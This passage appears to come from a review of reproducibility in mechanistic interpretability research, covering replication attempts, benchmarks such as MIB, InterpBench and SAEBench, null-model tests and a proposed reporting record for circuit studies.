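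Trott tested two of these, timing and position, on heads that attend to the previous token. The test used nine random seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, a head's score is

$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1),$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$. A head that always looks one token back scores 1.

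In models of all four sizes, strong previous-token heads formed after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in their highest scores. Heads in larger models formed slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 within a size and 0.95 between sizes, but any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The fact that the curves began to rise at about the same point in all four sizes is better evidence that the timing generalises.

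The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and across model sizes they tended only weakly towards the middle layers. A second team that looked for a head at its published position in a model trained from another seed could therefore miss one nearby.

Trott's result is encouraging but modest. Attending to the previous token is one of the simplest things an attention head can do, and all the models came from one family with the same training data. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, not whether they affected the predictions. Two heads with the same attention pattern could still pass on different information.

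### Which software the replicators used

| Attempt | Kind | Software | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MechEvalAgent on the acronym project | reproduction | the project's code, run in notebooks | 0.72 instead of 0.66 |
| Khatri's second training run | reproduction | the original PyTorch pipeline | identical scores |
| Jacopin on steering in Llama 3.2 3B | replication | Jacopin's own Rust code | main result confirmed |
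| Jacopin on planning at the newline | generalisation | the same Rust code, checked against circuit-tracer | not recovered |
| Trott on previous-token heads | generalisation | Hugging Face transformers | consistent timing, less consistent position |

A shared library was most clearly useful as a reference for new code. Jacopin compared the Rust version of the transcoders with Anthropic's circuit-tracer, and all 90 of the top features checked matched, with differences of about one part in a million. A mistake in the basic transcoder code is therefore unlikely to explain the missing plan. But comparing features with a reference implementation helps only if both programs read the same tensor. Jacopin's earlier code had read activations from the wrong hook point and reported active rhyme features at the last token. At the correct hook point, their activation was exactly zero.

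Trott didn't need an interpretability library because attention weights are a standard output of Hugging Face's models. In the MechEvalAgent projects, common execution failures included missing packages and tensors with the wrong shape, especially in the residual stream and attention heads. A shared interface could prevent some of these errors. But none of the studies compared the same work with and without a shared library, so they don't show how much difference one makes.

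If a replicator verifies the original findings first and they then fail to hold in a different setup, the replicator's code is less likely to be the cause. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) set out to follow this order in reproducing a TransformerLens study of how models handle facts that the prompt contradicts. Jacopin couldn't verify the original findings first because Claude 3.5 Haiku is closed.

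### Why there is no overall replication rate

Nobody can combine these attempts into a success rate for the field, because the studies don't describe choosing their targets at random. Replicators have good reasons to prefer famous findings, small models and public code, which may make their targets easier to replicate than most. But surprising claims may also attract more attempts because people doubt them, and it is hard to know which effect is larger.

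Unpublished attempts are another gap in the evidence. Researchers are unlikely to write a paper about giving up after two days of installation errors, or about getting the expected number in an afternoon.

The samples are also small. If exactly eight of the ten human repositories failed a reproducibility item, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from 44% to 97%, even if the repositories had been a random sample. The failures also range from a missing brace to a circuit that ranks the wrong answer above the correct one, so a single percentage would not show how many affect a scientific claim.

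To estimate a rate, someone would have to list the findings published in a given period, draw a random sample and have outside teams attempt each finding in the sample. They would need to report reproduction, replication and generalisation separately, and count the attempts that ended because the code or model was unavailable.

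## Reporting standards for activation studies

Several of the replication attempts required settings that the original team hadn't written down, such as intervention strength or prompt format. General reporting standards for machine learning papers wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because they weren't designed for activation studies.

### Checklists, badges and workshop rules

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. Authors state whether they give enough information to reproduce the main results, whether they share code and data, which settings they used, and whether they report error bars or significance tests. They can answer "no" to an item if they explain why, and this alone doesn't lead to rejection. They can keep their code private if they offer another reasonable way to reproduce the result, such as a full description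 of the algorithm or access to a hosted model.

Authors must therefore complete the checklist, but they don't have to follow most of the practices on it. Reviewers rarely test the answers by running the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, human experts needed an average of 2.2 hours to check one interpretability project. At that rate, checking all 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would take about 47,000 hours.

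The ACM's artefact badges involve a check, but authors choose whether to apply. Separate badges cover making code and data available, code that evaluators found to work, and results that another team has obtained. None specifies what a study of activations must record. An author could answer every question on the NeurIPS checklist in good faith and earn a badge for working code without reporting that the library had centred the weights.

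Some rules for interpretability come from BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on analysing language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which entrants had to upload their circuits in a fixed format, and the organisers scored the circuits on prompts the entrants had not seen. These rules applied only to the four teams that took part.

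There may be no formal standard for activation studies in general. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes circuit evaluation metrics as largely unstandardised, and researchers who want stricter reporting have proposed their own procedures instead of citing an established one.

### Benchmarks as standards

A benchmark can standardise choices that authors following a checklist would only have to disclose. The relevant benchmarks here are InterpBench, SAEBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which has two tracks.

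| Benchmark | Held fixed | What the user supplies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIB, circuits | four models, four tasks, prompts and their counterfactuals | circuits of nine sizes, or importance scores for all components | faithfulness across the sizes |
| MIB, concepts | models, tasks, counterfactuals and a hypothesis about the algorithm | a way to split activations into features, and the features for one concept | how often swapping those features has the predicted effect |
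| InterpBench | 86 small transformers with known circuits | a ranking of each model's edges | how well the ranking separates true edges from the rest |
| SAEBench | code and data for eight metrics, and over 200 SAEs for comparison | an SAE | one result per metric |

MIB pairs every prompt with a fixed counterfactual, a second prompt that supplies the replacement activations. The choice of counterfactual partly defines the task. If it swaps a name for a random one, for example, the test measures how the model chooses between the right name and the random one. The benchmark includes 10,000 IOI prompts for finding circuits, 10,000 for tuning, and two test sets of 1,000 each, one of which is private and uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

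Let $m$ be the average difference between the logits of the correct answer and the counterfactual's answer. MIB defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ as

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model −4 and the circuit 2. Its faithfulness is then $6/8$, or 75%. Wang and colleagues' formula for the IOI circuit, which has no term for the ablated model, would give $2/4$, or 50%. A percentage without its formula is therefore hard to interpret.

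MIB plots $f$ against circuit size, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. A high CPR means that circuits do the task well, possibly better than the full model, while a low CMD means that they behave like the full model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits have a CMD of 0.75, compared with 0.03 for circuits from the input version of EAP-IG.

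The same method has a CPR of 1.85 on that task. The two numbers can't describe the same circuits, because an average faithfulness of 1.85 requires a CMD of at least 0.85. Presumably the evaluation ranked edges by signed score for one metric and by absolute value for the other. Anyone who quotes both numbers should say how the circuits for each were chosen.

A good score on one task or model may not carry over to another. In the BlackboxNLP competition, a method that scores whole paths had a CMD (lower is better) of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2, among the best results. On the same task in Qwen 2.5, it scored 0.57, not far below the 0.72 of random circuits. The entry with the strongest CMD scores overall scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where ordinary EAP scored 0.09.

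MIB's other track tests whether certain features hold a concept. For example, a user might claim that two features in Llama hold the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The evaluation replaces the values of these features with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the claim is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

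A high score at the best layer doesn't show that a method has isolated the concept. On easy science questions in Gemma 2, replacing the entire residual vector at the best layer gave the predicted answer 100% of the time, compared with 94% for the best trained method. Copying the whole vector late in the network copies the answer along with everything else. The average over layers is more informative. It was 63% for the whole vector and 88% for the trained method. On these tests, SAE features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation.

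*InterpBench* addresses a gap in MIB, which can't be used to check whether a circuit in GPT-2 contains the right edges because nobody knows which edges are right. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to follow known programs, mostly written for Tracr. They replaced activations in both the program and the transformer with values from another input, and penalised the transformer when the two outputs differed. They also penalised any change in the output when they replaced activations outside the intended circuit.

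The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing should give about 0.5. On 16 of the models, ACDC clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to prune, although earlier tests had found little difference between the two.

This ranking may not hold for ordinary language models. Each InterpBench model runs a single small algorithm, and the one for IOI has only six layers with four heads each. Gupta and colleagues also found very small gradients in their models, possibly because of the training method, and small gradients put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. When they ablated components by setting activations to zero, some components outside the supposedly known circuit affected the output, so even this ground truth depends on the ablation method.

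Mueller and colleagues included a small IOI model of this kind in MIB. Patching every edge exactly, instead of estimating its effect, gave a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 but an AUROC of only 0.28 on the model with a known circuit, below the 0.44 of random scores. Because this method is slow, they had to use fewer prompts, which may have worsened its results. A method can therefore get an excellent faithfulness score on one model and fail to find the true edges in another. Since the two results come from different models, they don't prove that the GPT-2 circuit is wrong.

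In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) evaluated sparse autoencoders (SAEs), training most of them on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia 160M. The metrics measure reconstruction, how well a language model can describe the features, how well a few features identify a concept, and how cleanly the SAE separates concepts. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once, did best on five of the eight metrics despite slightly worse reconstruction, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more useful features.

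Karvonen and colleagues required every metric to be deterministic. A fixed random seed makes a score repeatable, but it also hides how much the score depends on that seed. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, who had also worked on SAEBench, ran its metrics five times with different seeds on one unchanged Gemma Scope SAE:

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
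|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column shows the smallest gap between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise, about 3.93 standard deviations. For targeted probe perturbation, which removes the features for one class and checks that only that class's probe degrades, this threshold is almost as large as the score. When Chanin removed 500 features instead of 50, scores on both this metric and spurious correlation removal fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse.

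Chanin also trained four similar types of Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On several metrics, the best type was different for each seed. Only seven of 34 metrics separated the four types with any confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. A small lead on SAEBench from one training run is therefore weak evidence that a new type of SAE is better.

### Dead salmon and null models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, 120 tests on noise give six "significant" results on average.

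*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. An analysis produces a "dead salmon" when it returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, such as a network with random weights. The paper cites earlier work in which saliency maps, probes, SAEs and circuit searches all produced plausible explanations of random networks. In its own demonstration, some activations of a randomly initialised BERT correlated with the sentiment of film reviews, and a probe on them predicted that sentiment better than chance.

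A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the weak correlations. It doesn't remove the probe's success, because the random network still passes on information about which words the review contains. The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with randomised versions of it. The researcher runs the same analysis on $B$ such versions and calculates

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

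where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ the score of randomised version $b$. With 20 versions the smallest possible $p$ is $1/21$, or 0.048, so 20 are enough for a result below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network.

The paper tries this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each:

| Task and model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
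|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | every layer is clearly better | no layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech, BERT | clearly better | only the middle layers are better |
| Coordinates of places, Pythia 160M | clearly better, even in the embeddings | better by the final layers |

In the third task, the randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, and probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates.

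This probing experiment gives no evidence that BERT's layers compute sentiment, though BERT may still have information about it. Passing the test would rule out only the null model that the researcher chose. Shuffling the labels, for instance, tests whether a probe can find a pattern in noise, while randomising the weights tests whether training mattered.

The paper also answers several objections. One is that the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics. The paper argues that many of these methods, such as probes with limited capacity, are themselves statistical fixes. It also argues that tests of usefulness can produce false positives, in response to the objection that an explanation only has to be useful. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses.

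A null model can't help when several explanations fit equally well. In one of the paper's examples, two components $A$ and $B$ both copy the input $X$, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only $A$, only $B$ or both gives the right output every time. Setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 rules out the circuit with only $B$, because the model outputs 1 and that circuit outputs 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. A study that hasn't made these interventions should report all three circuits, but in a large network it is often unclear which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

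### A minimum record for one study

The table shows what a team could record if it retested the published 26-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Entries marked "suggested" go beyond the NeurIPS checklist and MIB's rules.

| Field | Entry for the IOI study | Existing requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Model revision | `openai-community/gpt2` with its full commit hash | NeurIPS: version of the model; exact hash suggested |
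| Tokenizer and special tokens | same commit; no beginning-of-sequence token; left padding | suggested |
| Library versions | TransformerLens 2.11.0, with a lockfile for all other packages | NeurIPS: software environment, if the team shares code |
| Weight processing | none (`from_pretrained_no_processing`) | suggested |
| Hook points | `blocks.{0–11}.attn.hook_z`, with the positions at which each of the 26 heads stays intact | suggested |
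| Precision and attention kernel | fp32 with TF32 off; step-by-step attention; batches of 32 | NeurIPS: type of hardware; the rest suggested |
| Prompts and sampling seed | 1,000 prompts from the 15 templates, saved as token IDs; seed 0 | NeurIPS: data; MIB: fixed prompts; token IDs and seed suggested |
| Ablation and metric | each template's mean over 1,000 sentences with three unrelated names; average logit difference of the circuit divided by that of the model | fixed by MIB for its entries; otherwise suggested |
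| Number of resamples | 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the results per prompt | NeurIPS: error bars and how the team calculated them; number suggested |
| Null comparison | 100 random sets of 26 heads, with the same number in each layer as the circuit | MIB includes random circuits; otherwise suggested |
| Expected outputs and tolerances | both averages to six digits, with one tolerance for the saved prompts and another for new ones | NeurIPS: main results; tolerances suggested |

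Even for the fields that existing requirements cover, authors mostly have to disclose only what they did. NeurIPS authors, for example, must say whether they report error bars, but they may answer that they don't.

The study needs two tolerances because reproductions and replications can depart from the original result for different reasons. A team that reproduces the study by rerunning the saved prompts should see only rounding differences, while a team that replicates it with new prompts will also see sampling variation. If the true share of prompts on which GPT-2 prefers the right name is 99.3%, a new sample of 1,000 will usually give between 98.8% and 99.8%. A result of 99.0% would be unremarkable for new prompts but would suggest a mistake for the saved ones.

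Random circuits are a better null model here than a network with random weights. An untrained GPT-2's average logit difference between the two names is close to zero, so dividing by it would give meaningless percentages. If none of the 100 random circuits recovers as much as the published one, the formula for $\hat p$ gives $1/101$, or about 0.01.

If the team searches for a new circuit instead of testing a known one, it should also rerun the search on resampled prompts and report how much the circuits overlap, even if it does not adopt the proposed 0.8 threshold. CircuitScores files can hold the component scores but lack several of the other fields, so the team should include the record with them.

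The record should also limit the claim to the model tested. Trott defines a model instance as an architecture with particular initial parameters and training data. This study examines one instance, so its result applies to GPT-2 small but may not hold for a copy trained from another seed.

### The cost to authors

Most of these fields take almost no effort to record if a script saves them during the run, but reconstructing them a year later may be impossible. The bootstrap also takes little compute because it reuses stored results.

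The null comparison takes more computing. Running 100 random circuits on 1,000 prompts of about 20 tokens requires processing two million tokens. A GPU that sustains 10 trillion operations per second would need about 50 seconds for GPT-2 small and 53 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model. Repeating a slow circuit search 100 times could take days. For such studies, running 20 repetitions and clearly reporting that number would be a sensible compromise.

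A long form may also encourage authors to fill in fields without thinking. Generating the record from the code is better, because the record then describes what the program did instead of what the authors remember. Small teams would benefit from a library that does this.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Fixed settings make results comparable, but they can also lead a whole field to repeat the same error. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that studying the same tasks can produce methods that work only on those tasks. They included multiple-choice and science questions in MIB partly because few people had studied these tasks. But all of MIB's circuit scores use counterfactual ablation, which favours methods that search with the same ablation. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP had a CMD (lower is better) of 0.03 when it searched with counterfactual values and 0.29 when it searched with means.

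Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness can be used to identify the better of two circuits. They replaced some edges in known circuits with others, without changing the circuits' size, and measured each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence. On separate prompts, they counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for the Greater-Than task, the correct answer.

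With mean ablation on IOI, faithfulness ranked the circuit with worse answers higher in 33.9% of comparisons between the published circuit and an edited one. The higher-ranked circuit agreed with the model 6.6 percentage points less often on average. When the ablation used values from other prompts instead, this happened in 4.4% of comparisons, and the average drop in agreement was 0.33 points. With zero ablation on Greater-Than, faithfulness ranked two edited circuits in the wrong order 53.4% of the time, about as often as random choice would.

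Geng and colleagues attribute this to the ablation, which feeds the remaining components inputs they wouldn't normally receive. Restoring some of the model's original signals reversed the wrong choice in 96 of 100 cases, but the researchers selected these cases, so 96% is not a general success rate. Their measure of the "better" circuit also comes from a model with replaced activations, so a circuit could score well on it for the same wrong reason.

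If every team had to use mean ablation and KL divergence, many could agree on inferior circuits, and their agreement would look like successful replication. Requiring authors to record their settings avoids this risk because they can still choose them. Benchmark designers can keep one common setting for comparison and ask for a second result under a different ablation. In the IOI study, that would mean repeating the test with values from other prompts and reporting both percentages.

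A mistake in shared code is also easier to correct than many separate mistakes in private code. Chanin could test SAEBench's metrics once for all their users because the metrics are public code with fixed settings. If a metric or default turns out to be faulty, complete records let other researchers find the affected studies and rerun them.
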